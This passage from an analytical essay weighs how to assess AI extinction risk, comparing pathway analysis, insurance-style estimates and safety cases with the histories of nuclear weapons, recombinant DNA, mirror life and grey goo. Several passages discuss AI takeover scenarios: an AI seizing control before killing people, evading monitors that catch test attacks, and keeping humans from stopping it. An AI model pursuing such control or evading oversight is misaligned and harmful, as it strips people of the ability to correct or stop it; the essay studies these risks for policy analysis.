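*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply published by the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would keep to the three routes RAND considered. It also argues that a conqueror seldom needs to kill everyone to gain control. In 1940 the Netherlands, with 9 million people, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150, roughly 0.01% of the population. An AI that had gained control in this way could take as long as it liked to kill everyone else.

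One reader responded that the Observatory should have named a method RAND had missed, and that losing control is a different outcome from extinction. The outcomes are different, but losing control could lead to extinction, and RAND didn't test that pathway. People who could hide from a pandemic might not be able to hide from whoever governed them. The Dutch example has the same weakness as the Chilean one, though, because the Netherlands surrendered to an army that had already invaded.

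Vermeer doesn't think the findings justify stopping AI development, since people care a lot about its benefits. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most dangerous greenhouse gases, improving surveillance for pandemics and funding research on AI safety. Most of these measures would help even if AI turned out to be harmless, and he arrived at them by studying pathways in outline.

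### Putting a price on imagined disasters

Some analysts want to go further and quantify the risk of disasters that have never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting a method from terrorism insurance to AI. A US government programme describes an imaginary attack in detail, down to the wind direction, and asks insurers to estimate their losses. For AI, one group would write a story about a catastrophe. Underwriters, who price risks for insurance companies, would work independently of the writers to estimate how often such an event might happen and how much damage it would do. An agency would then publish the results and commission another story.

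If λ is the expected number of such events a year and ξ is the average loss from each, the expected annual loss is λ × ξ. An event that happened once every 200 years and cost $100 billion would have an expected loss of $500 million a year. An analyst who relied on past disasters would miss most of this. If π is the share of the imagined risk that such an analyst happened to notice anyway, the underestimate is

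(1 − π) × λ × ξ

With π at 20%, it comes to $400 million a year.

This result depends on the underwriters being right on average. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors but assume in their basic model that these cancel out, and they admit that the estimates cannot be checked unless a catastrophe occurs. They also consider what would happen if anxious writers and underwriters exaggerated the danger. The method seems better suited to disasters that most people would survive than to extinction, which has no agreed price.

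Carpenter and colleagues want richly detailed stories, which is more than the partial-account position requires. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that extra complexity was worthwhile when the data were so poor. Jackson and colleagues also point out that a model can be useful even if its totals are unreliable. Two models might disagree widely about the annual damage from cyberattacks but agree that one safeguard would prevent more of it than another, and that might be enough for a government choosing between the safeguards.

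### What no list can show

Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Their estimate leaves out the third group. Each new story makes the list of imagined catastrophes longer, but nobody can tell how many are still missing. This completeness problem affects every kind of pathway analysis.

Jackson and colleagues say many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk. If the pathways on a list carry a combined risk of 2%, and the estimates for them are right, the true risk is at least 2% and could be much higher, because the list may leave out other pathways. A lower bound can be enough to justify a safeguard, but it can't show that a system is safe.

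A more systematic search helps. In one method that Jackson and colleagues discuss, assessors work through what a system can do, what it knows, what it can reach and which parts of society it could affect, instead of starting with familiar scenarios. They may find combinations that nobody had considered, but they can still only recognise dangers they understand.

One usual answer is to add a reserve for causes that aren't on the list. If L is the combined risk from the listed pathways and u is the share of the total risk that comes from unlisted ones, then

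total risk = L / (1 − u)

If L, the listed risk, is 2%, the total is 3% when a third of the risk is unlisted and 20% when nine-tenths of it is. In an older industry, analysts could estimate u, the unlisted share, by counting the accidents that earlier assessments had failed to foresee. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and in experiments people have tended to assign too little probability to causes missing from a list. If new rounds of stories kept producing pathways unlike the old ones, that would suggest that u is large, but u could still be large if they stopped, because the writers might only have run out of ideas.

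Much of the dispute between the capability and mechanism positions is about u, the share of the risk that comes from unlisted pathways. MIRI expects any list of attacks to miss most of what a superintelligence might do. On that view, u is close to one and studying the listed pathways reveals very little. Critics who want a mechanism would reply that nobody has any evidence for such a number. The partial-account position is most useful for systems that people understand well enough for u to be modest, and nobody knows how far beyond today's systems that condition holds.

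The other usual answer is a safety case, in which a developer must argue, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Outsiders don't have to prove the system dangerous by finding a pathway to harm. The developer doesn't have to list every pathway either, if it can show that the system lacks something they all require. For example, a model that reliably fails at long tasks unless humans help can't follow any pathway that depends on its doing such tasks alone, including pathways nobody has thought of. RAND's four requirements could serve the same purpose if they applied to every pathway.

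Jackson and colleagues caution that safety cases are not meant to cover every risk or to estimate probabilities, but they see risk models as a source of evidence for safety cases. Some of that evidence could come from answering the narrower questions that Sienicki and Sienicki propose, such as how often people detect a given dangerous behaviour in time, and how often they stop it once detected. If monitors caught 90% of test attacks in time and staff stopped 80% of those, 28% would still get through. Developers can run tests like these on existing systems, which partly meets the demand for testable claims, though Sienicki and Sienicki accept that the results may not hold for more capable systems.

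### Objections from both sides

People who accept the capability argument worry that a list of pathways will reassure governments too much. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger, that analysts who have spent years imagining disasters may underestimate the ones they haven't imagined. Most risk models also describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence. Jackson and colleagues note that real attackers change their tactics, and a superintelligence might change its tactics faster than anyone could revise the model.

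Critics on the mechanism side object more to the numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept an expert's feeling about extinction as a basis for policy, and dividing one guess into ten smaller guesses doesn't turn it into a measurement. Qualified experts are so scarce that some researchers have tried using AI models to simulate them. Jackson and colleagues point out that this is circular, because the models are built in much the same way as the systems they are assessing. Still, dividing the guess lets different specialists check its parts, even if nobody can check the total. A biologist, for example, can say whether an epidemic would reach isolated communities, as Benthall wanted.

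The opposite complaint about safety cases is that they require more than any developer could supply. A developer can argue that a weak model lacks a dangerous ability, but a superintelligence would have nearly all such abilities, so the case would have to rest on its aims or on the barriers around it. According to Hubinger, Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. It therefore could not honestly make a safety case based on the system's aims, and a law requiring such a case would amount to a ban for now.

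## What the first assessors of nuclear weapons knew and did not know

Physicists began warning governments about atomic bombs in the 1930s, years before anyone could build one. People who fear superintelligence cite them because they were right to worry even though they couldn't say how a bomb would reach a city. Whether this precedent helps the capability position depends on what the physicists knew. They had to judge how much energy a bomb would release, how that energy would hurt people, how anyone could deliver the bomb, and who might want to.

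### Szilard's warnings

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from the Nazis to England, had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Physicists knew that atomic nuclei hold a great deal of energy but had no practical way to release it. Szilard thought that if a neutron, an uncharged particle, could make a nucleus of some element give off two neutrons, each of those could do the same to another nucleus, and the reaction would double at every step. He patented the idea and, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, warned the British government that someone might make explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs".

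Szilard did not know of any element that behaved this way, and some of the reactions in his patent needed particles that nobody had observed. In September 1935 he explained his ideas to the army's research department at Woolwich, and the War Office (1935) replied that it saw no reason to keep the patent secret. The government eventually agreed to secrecy. Leading British physicists thought the scheme would not work, and Weart notes that they were right about the reactions Szilard then had in mind.

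Szilard's case is the nearest nuclear equivalent of the capability argument, because he feared a power that he could not show how to obtain. He was right, but an official in 1935 had little reason to think so. Inventors were also offering the British government death rays, and the official would have found it hard to tell a good hunch about nuclei from a bad one.

Szilard's case became far stronger after December 1938, when chemists in Berlin discovered that neutrons can split uranium nuclei, a process called fission. He now had an element to test, and a laboratory could find out whether each fission released enough neutrons to keep the reaction going. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, to keep the work secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down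 a possibility he thought unlikely, while Szilard wanted to assume it would happen and take precautions.

By the middle of March 1939, teams in New York and Paris had detected the neutrons, and the New York team estimated about two per fission. Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but delay publication. The Paris team, led by Frédéric Joliot, decided to publish, partly because they thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all. Weart considers this entirely correct for the kind of bomb people then had in mind, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. However, someone outside the Paris team soon thought of a better design.

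### The energy in a kilogram of uranium

By one account, Fermi reacted to the discovery of fission by working out how big a hole a kilogram of uranium would make in Manhattan. He could do this because Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had already calculated that one fission releases about 200 million electronvolts of energy. Burning fuel releases only a few electronvolts per atom.

Serber and Condon (1943), in *The Los Alamos Primer*, set out the calculation for scientists arriving at the laboratory that would build the bomb. They used a slightly lower figure, 170 million electronvolts. In modern units, the steps are:

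1. One fission releases 170 million electronvolts, which is 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ joules.
2. A kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily, contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei.
3. If every nucleus splits, the kilogram releases (2.7 × 10⁻¹¹) × (2.6 × 10²⁴) = 7 × 10¹³ joules.
4. A ton of TNT releases 3.6 × 10⁹ joules, so the kilogram is worth 7 × 10¹³ ÷ 3.6 × 10⁹, or about 20,000 tons of TNT.

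The chain reaction would take about 80 doublings to split the whole kilogram. Each doubling takes around a hundred-millionth of a second, so the reaction would last less than a millionth of a second.

Serber and Condon then estimated the radius within which the blast would destroy buildings, which grows with the cube root of the energy. For an ordinary bomb containing half a ton of TNT, that radius is about 150 feet. Five kilograms of uranium-235, completely split, would release as much energy as 100,000 tons of TNT, or 200,000 times as much as the ordinary bomb. The cube root of 200,000 is about 58, so the radius would be about 58 × 150 = 8,700 feet, which they rounded up to two miles.

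The same rule works quite well for the bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima two years later. It exploded with the energy of about 15,000 tons of TNT, for which the rule gives a radius of nearly nine-tenths of a mile. The bomb destroyed almost everything within about a mile, although fires did much of the damage and the rule covers only blast.

None of these steps depends on an aircraft, a boat or an enemy. Delivery determines whom a bomb reaches, but the physicists could estimate what it would do to those people because they knew how it caused harm. Armies and industrial accidents had already provided plenty of evidence of what explosions do to buildings and bodies. The danger also depended on the weight of the material, so inspectors could later account for the material by quantity.

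### From Einstein's letter to a bomb design

In August 1939, in a letter that Szilard had largely drafted, Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium seemed almost certain to be possible in the immediate future (Einstein 1939, *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*). He thought it conceivable, "though much less certain", that the reaction could be used to make extremely powerful bombs. A single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, he wrote, but such bombs might be too heavy to carry by air.

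Einstein had little evidence about anyone's intentions. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, was attached to an institute in Berlin that was repeating some of the American experiments. His requests were correspondingly modest. He suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, find a supply of uranium ore and help pay for experiments. Roosevelt set up a committee, which began by providing $6,000.

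Einstein was right about the danger, but a bomb made from a large mass of ordinary uranium would have been useless. *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* explained why to the British government in 1940. Fast neutrons can't sustain a chain reaction in ordinary uranium, because too many of them slow down and are absorbed by uranium-238, its most common form. Some physicists hoped to avoid this by slowing the neutrons even more, but a reaction with slow neutrons would take so long that the bomb would burst before much of the uranium had split. The bomb would release about as much energy as ordinary high explosive.

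The solution was to separate the rare uranium-235 and use it nearly pure. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Rudolf Peierls had published a formula in 1939 for the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. He did not put in any numbers, because physicists knew them only roughly. Around February 1940 Frisch asked him what would happen in a large piece of pure uranium-235.

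Frisch and Peierls calculated that a neutron would travel 2.6 centimetres, on average, before splitting a nucleus. They put the critical radius at 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres, and a sphere of that size would weigh only 600 grams. But they had assumed that a uranium-235 nucleus was about three times as big a target for neutrons as it really is, which made their distance about three times too short. Mass grows with the cube of the radius, so their critical mass was about 30 times too small. According to *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), their analysis was still fundamentally sound.

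Frisch and Peierls described the harm in much more detail than how to deliver the bomb. They wrote that the blast would probably destroy the centre of a big city, and that a radioactive cloud could kill people several miles downwind. People entering the area days later might also die. They expected no shelter to protect large numbers of people, and thought Britain might not want to use a weapon that killed so many civilians. For delivery, they advised keeping the two halves of the bomb a few inches apart in transit, and suggested exploding it underwater near a naval base. They said their only real uncertainty was the critical mass, which could be determined as soon as scientists had separated a small amount of uranium-235.

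The British government's MAUD Committee (1941) began its investigation "with more skepticism than belief". In July 1941 it concluded that a bomb containing 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235 would do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT. That is less than 1% of the energy that splitting all the uranium would release, because the committee expected the bomb to blow itself apart long before most of its fuel had split. Nobody had ever exploded an atomic bomb, so to judge the effect on a city the committee looked at the 1917 explosion of a munitions ship at Halifax, Canada, which had destroyed almost everything for about three-quarters of a mile around.

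The committee also planned for a bomber to drop the bomb by parachute. Inside it, a gun weighing no more than a ton would fire two pieces of uranium together. The committee estimated that a uranium plant would cost £5 million and that the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The Hiroshima bomb did fire one piece of uranium into another, but it contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, weighed over four tons and was ready in 1945. The whole American project, which also made plutonium, cost about $2 billion.

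The MAUD Committee admitted that nobody could test the principle on a small scale, because anything below the critical mass doesn't explode. But others could check the calculations. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office, American officials asked a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton to assess the critical mass and destructive power of a bomb, partly to verify the British results.

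By 1943 Serber and Condon put the critical mass of a bare sphere at roughly 60 kilograms, a hundred times the 1940 estimate, while the estimated energy in each kilogram had changed by less than a fifth. Someone who doubted every detail of the early designs could therefore still have relied on the energy estimate, which was what made the bomb frightening.

### A forecast about politics

In June 1945, with the bomb nearly ready, some of the scientists who had worked on it wrote to the US Secretary of War from the project's laboratory in Chicago about what governments would do with it. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), whose committee included Szilard, opposed a surprise attack on Japan and called for an international agreement to control nuclear weapons. They warned that without one, the first use would mean "a flying start of an unlimited armaments race". They also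 forecast that other countries might have bombs within ten years (quoted in Nuclear Museum, *The Franck Report*, 2017).

The first assessors knew about the bomb's energy and blast and the aircraft that could carry it, but they had no formula for predicting an arms race and did not claim to speak with authority on international policy. Arms Control Wonk (2011) recounts that the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, and his advisers found the assessors' recommendations unpersuasive. The advisers included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the design of the bomb.

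The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and by the mid-1980s the world had around 70,000 nuclear warheads. Franck and his colleagues had correctly predicted the arms race from an outline of how rival governments would behave. But no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so an accurate forecast of the arms race was not enough to predict how many people would die.

### The bomb that Germany was not building

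Almost everyone who worked on the early bomb projects feared that Germany would get there first. Frisch and Peierls had no information that Germans had thought of using separated uranium-235, but the underlying research was public, and a separation plant might be small enough to escape notice. They suggested watching the uranium mines and the movements of Klaus Clusius, a Munich chemist who had invented a good method of separating isotopes. The MAUD Committee's evidence was Germany's great effort to get heavy water, which slows neutrons down. The committee thought heavy water was of little immediate use in war, but it also thought the Germans might have realised this.

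German scientists wrote to their War Office in 1939 about an explosive far more powerful than any other, and the War Office agreed to fund research. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the remaining work was mainly on a reactor.

The Allies learned this from the Alsos mission, a team of American soldiers and scientists who followed the advancing armies through Europe. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers left behind by Weizsäcker, whose job in Berlin had worried Einstein five years earlier. The papers showed that Germany had no bomb and was not close to having one. In April 1945 the mission found the most advanced German reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction, in a cave at Haigerloch.

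The physicists correctly identified the hazard of nuclear weapons but misjudged the threat from Germany. They knew from physics what a determined country could build, but physics gave them almost no information about whether Germany was building it. Germany's uranium purchases, heavy water and busy physicists were consistent with a bomb, a reactor or ordinary research. The fear was still reasonable in 1940, because wrongly dismissing the threat could have meant losing the war.

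The Allies built the atomic bomb because they expected Germany to build one, and they continued after learning that it had not. Joseph Rotblat was the only physicist at Los Alamos who left the project on hearing this. AI companies that keep building because they expect a less careful competitor to develop advanced AI first are making the same kind of judgement, and they too need evidence about what the competitor is actually doing.

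### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might be hot enough to make light nuclei fuse, which would release more energy. Oppenheimer took the problem to Compton. According to Nautilus, they discussed whether a bomb could start a runaway reaction in the hydrogen of the oceans or the nitrogen of the air, which would have killed everyone.

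Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, recalled in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Edward Teller quickly accepted that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, then gave the problem to Emil Konopinski to work out in detail. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in 1946 as report LA-602.

For the air to burn, fusing nitrogen would have to produce energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation, so LA-602 compared the two rates. Physicists had not measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and LA-602 deliberately overestimated the danger wherever there was uncertainty. It assumed that nuclei fused as often as their size would allow and that every fusion released the largest plausible amount of energy. Even with these assumptions, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature.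 The ratio of losses to gains was lowest, at about 1.6, when the air was around a hundred billion degrees.

No bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature. According to the abstract, which is reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the bomb would have needed a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. The core of the first atomic bomb, tested in New Mexico in July 1945, would have fitted in a person's hand.

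This is the best historical example for people who hold the mechanism position. Teller proposed a specific physical process by which a nuclear bomb could cause human extinction, so Konopinski and other specialists could calculate whether it would happen. They showed that it almost certainly wouldn't. They could not have done that calculation if Teller had said only that such a powerful bomb might somehow destroy the world.

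Compton later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. LA-602 contains no such probability. It gives a ratio of losses to gains, which other physicists could check. Although the problem consisted entirely of physics, LA-602 does not rule out that the air might burn in some less simple way. It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

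### A weapon without a known limit

Fusion also offered a way to build a much bigger bomb. After the Soviet test in August 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to develop a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. The plan was to use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, reported that once designers had solved the problem of ignition, there would be "no limit to the explosive power of the bomb itself" except the need to deliver it. Deuterium is cheap, and designers could keep adding more. The committee thought an aircraft could carry a weapon hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs, while a ship or submarine could carry one of any size.

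The committee did not know how to build the weapon. It could not estimate the cost, and said that only a full test would show whether a design worked. It still judged that an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

The committee advised against developing the super bomb. Six members wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce one. The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build one.

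President Truman decided to go ahead in January 1950. A history that Bethe wrote in 1952, described in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), makes clear that nearly every important assumption about the existing design had proved wrong within months. In August 1950 it was still impossible to say whether any such weapon was feasible, according to Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950). Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different design in 1951. The first full test, code-named Mike, took place in November 1952 and released about 700 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb.

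Delivery remained a problem even then. In 1949 one supporter of the Super had heard that its estimated weight was within a B-36 bomber's capacity, as he wrote in a document published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Mike weighed an estimated 82 tons (National Security Archive, 2015), about twice what a B-36 could lift.

This episode supports the capability position better than the atomic bomb does. The committee was wrong about the route but right that there probably was one, and it had good reason to be alarmed before anyone could draw a workable weapon. Yet it could still calculate the harm. If the radius of destruction grows with the cube root of the energy, the area grows with the cube root squared:

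A ∝ E^(2/3)

A weapon with 100 times the energy therefore devastates about 20 times the area, and one with 1,000 times the energy devastates 100 times the area. The committee's majority gave these figures. Less than three weeks later, *Preliminary Survey of Physical Effects Produced by a Super Bomb* (Reines and Suydam, 1949) described the effects of a weapon that nobody knew how to make.

### Castle Bravo

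On 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. The designers expected it to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT, but it released the energy of 15 million.

The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, to do almost nothing. In the explosion, fast neutrons broke lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. The extra tritium fused, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium around the fuel.

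Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands, including Rongelap, where the US Navy did not evacuate residents for two days. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat outside the announced danger zone. All 23 crew members became ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September.

Bravo's designers had far more data than anyone has about superintelligence, and they knew exactly how their weapon would do harm. They still underestimated its yield by a factor of 2.5 because they overlooked one reaction. An error of that size would have exceeded the narrowest margin in LA-602 if the report had used best estimates instead of exaggerating the danger at every point.

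### How good the precedent is

The first assessors of nuclear weapons knew how a bomb would kill people, though at least until 1941 they could not describe how it would reach its target.

| | Energy release | Mechanism of harm | Delivery | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard, 1935 | Enormous in principle, with no known way to release it | Explosion | Not considered | Fear of war |
| Einstein, 1939 | Very large, from an unworkable design | Explosion | By boat, perhaps not by air | German uranium policy |
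| Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | Thousands of tons of TNT from 5 kg | Blast and radiation | Hardly considered | Germany, without direct evidence |
| MAUD Committee, 1941 | 1,800 tons of TNT from 11 kg | Blast and radiation | By bomber and parachute | Germany, from its interest in heavy water |
| Franck and colleagues, 1945 | Well understood | Blast and radiation | By existing bombers | A future arms race |
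| General Advisory Committee, 1949 | No known limit | Blast, heat and radiation | Uncertain by air, possible by ship | The Soviet Union |

In 1935, 1939 and 1949, the assessors also lacked a workable device to release the energy. That is different from lacking a mechanism of harm, which is what the energy then does to people. The position with AI is almost the reverse, because companies have a fair idea of how to build more capable systems, but nobody can calculate how much harm a given amount of capability would do. A chess rating converts into an expected score only because chess has fixed rules, and AI capability has no conversion into harm equivalent to 20,000 tons of TNT per kilogram.

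People who use the precedent for AI can reasonably reply that a bomb has one main way of doing damage, while a hostile superintelligence would choose among many, some of which people already understand very well. It could use engineered diseases, sabotage power supplies or get hold of nuclear weapons. On this view, the mechanisms are all known, and the critics are really asking which one the AI would pick. Assessing the danger doesn't require an answer to that, just as nobody in 1940 needed to know which city Germany would bomb first.

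The first assessors of nuclear weapons did not know everything about the harm these weapons could cause. Scientists did not work out until the 1980s that smoke from burning cities might block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world, which could kill far more people than the explosions. The blast and radiation effects foreseen in 1940 were enough to justify alarm, but they gave only a minimum estimate of the harm. A list of the ways AI could cause catastrophe may also give only a minimum.

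The point about unknown harms is sound, but the reply about choice is weaker. Frisch and Peierls could infer tens of thousands of deaths directly from the explosion of a bomb in a city. Someone who starts with a very capable AI has to explain how it would get a weapon, how it would keep people from stopping it, and why it would want to use the weapon. The nuclear precedent doesn't help with the last step. A bomb has no aims, and when the physicists had to guess the aims of the people who might build one, they misjudged Germany's.

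The precedent also supports concern more strongly than it supports drastic action. Einstein, who had no workable design, asked for little more than a go-between, a supply of ore and some research money. Frisch and Peierls wanted Britain to start production as rapidly as possible, but they had a design and calculations to support it. They also wanted scientists to separate at least a small amount of uranium-235 at once, which would test their figures. Spending rose as the evidence improved. The General Advisory Committee asked for a drastic step, giving up the Super, when there was no workable design for it. But the committee thought the United States would lose little, because ordinary atomic bombs were adequate for reprisals and the Super had no known civilian use. A government that gave up superintelligence, by contrast, might also be giving up cures for diseases.

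Szilard's argument for concern was strongest in 1939, when he could name a measurement that would show the danger to be much more or much less likely. This was the number of neutrons released per fission, and two laboratories measured it within weeks. MIRI and its critics have not agreed on any measurement of today's AI systems that would show the same about the danger from superintelligence.

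## How earlier warnings about other technologies turned out

Leo Szilard was right about atomic bombs, but a fair comparison also has to include people whose warnings about other technologies were wrong. The warnings about gene splicing, mirror-image bacteria, self-replicating machines, an early language model and Iraq's weapons programmes are useful cases because the feared harm was largely conjecture when they began.

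### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. They usually copied this recombinant DNA by putting it into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium. Other strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, warned that the new DNA might therefore spread among people, animals and plants. It might make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, give them genes for toxins or, if it came from tumour viruses, make cancer more common.

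Berg and the other signatories could outline a pathway from a laboratory flask to the gut and on to other bacteria, but they knew of no one who had fallen ill. They wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment, one involving genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins and the other involving DNA from animal viruses. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

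In February 1975, 155 people met at Asilomar in California to decide how recombinant DNA research should proceed. They included 21 journalists, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. The participants still found the danger extremely hard to estimate, and the organisers gave this as their reason for caution. The participants agreed that most of the research could resume if the safeguards for each experiment matched its estimated risk, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. The safest experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory hygiene. The riskiest needed air locks, showers and bacteria that could not grow outside the laboratory. The participants put off a few experiments altogether, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

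The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Its director, Fredrickson, recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who drafted them had consulted too few experts on infection, who knew that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to cause an epidemic. Benthall makes the same complaint about AI researchers who predict supervirus attacks. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research, but none became law. In January 1979 the NIH exempted many experiments and relaxed the precautions for others.

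Twenty years after Asilomar, Berg and Singer (1995) reported in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists had carried out millions of experiments without incident. They accepted that the people who had seen no risk had been right.

Most of the experiments had become unregulated by 1995, and the harm still didn't appear. This is strong evidence that the original fear about ordinary experiments was mistaken. A good safety record alone would not have shown this, because the safeguards might have prevented the harm. The absence of harm is much weaker evidence about the most dangerous experiments, because regulators never stopped restricting work with deadly pathogens and toxins.

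The warning did relatively little harm. It delayed some experiments by about seven months, and scientists then worked for several years under rules that were stricter than necessary. They could safely learn that the rules were too strict by studying weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories. A government that paused work on superintelligence would need some comparable way to learn whether the pause was still necessary.

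### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in either a left-handed or a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from one form and its DNA from the other. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and some scientists think doing so is more than ten years away, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*.

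In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* against taking the creation of mirror bacteria lightly. They argued that the bacteria might evade immune systems, cause disease in humans, animals and plants, and have few natural predators, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). In a long technical report, the scientists described how the bacteria might cause harm and spread, but nobody could test the whole pathway without making them.

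The scientists who warned about mirror life called for a moratorium and a public discussion. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that some of them had worked towards creating mirror life and decided to stop, and that they do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. A fund they set up asked the National Academies to hold a workshop on the science and possible rules. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to create mirror life was growing, BBC Science Focus reported. By July, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) had published advice in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends that the United States work with China and other scientific powers, because materials and skills are too widespread for secrecy to help.

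Nobody yet knows whether the warning about mirror bacteria is correct. If it persuades everyone not to make them, there will be none to study, and researchers may never find out.

Scientists acted against mirror life before anyone could demonstrate the harm, so people who want a ban on superintelligence may see it as a model. But those scientists had a specific biological reason to expect harm and could consult people who study immunity. They were also asking researchers to give up very little. Mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without making a living mirror cell. AI companies, however, have no agreed way to obtain the main benefits of superintelligence without building it.

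### Self-replicating nanotechnology

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler described another danger from things that copy themselves. He imagined "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including more assemblers. If one escaped and could live on ordinary plants and soil, its descendants might consume the living world and leave what became known as grey goo.

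Drexler worked out how quickly such machines could multiply. If each one takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself and nothing gets in the way, the number after *t* seconds is

N = 2^(t/1000)

After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion replicators. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, although Drexler pointed out that they would run out of raw materials long before that.

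Drexler's calculation of how quickly self-replicating assemblers would multiply looks similar to the one for a chain reaction in uranium. But physicists had observed fission, while nobody had built an assembler or knew how to. Drexler had described the harm in some detail without showing that the hazard was possible.

The fear reached a wide audience in 2000, when Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired*. He urged people to give up research on the most dangerous technologies, including self-replicating machines. Governments did not take his advice. In the same period the United States greatly increased its spending on nanotechnology, mostly for work on new materials, chemistry and electronics.

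Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, later argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to put atoms in the right places. Drexler replied that enzymes in living cells already build molecules without such fingers. Robert Freitas, another nanotechnology researcher, calculated that machines that spread very fast would release enough heat for defenders to detect them and have a chance to respond.

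In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported that they had seen no evidence that self-replicating machines would be possible in the foreseeable future. They were more concerned about people inhaling tiny manufactured particles. That year Drexler and his colleague Chris Phoenix argued that a molecular factory would not need parts that could survive and reproduce on their own, so nobody would have a reason to build machines that could accidentally become grey goo. They did not rule out someone making it deliberately. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

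Nobody has shown that grey goo is impossible. The fear receded because critics questioned whether anyone could build it, and the writer best known for raising it came to think that no manufacturer would need to. Critics of AI warnings can reasonably cite this as an example of a catastrophe that seemed plausible largely because nobody had examined the steps it required. AI differs in both respects, because companies already have working systems and are spending heavily to make them more capable. Mirror life is also more credible than grey goo, since ordinary bacteria already live and multiply in the wild.

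### GPT-2

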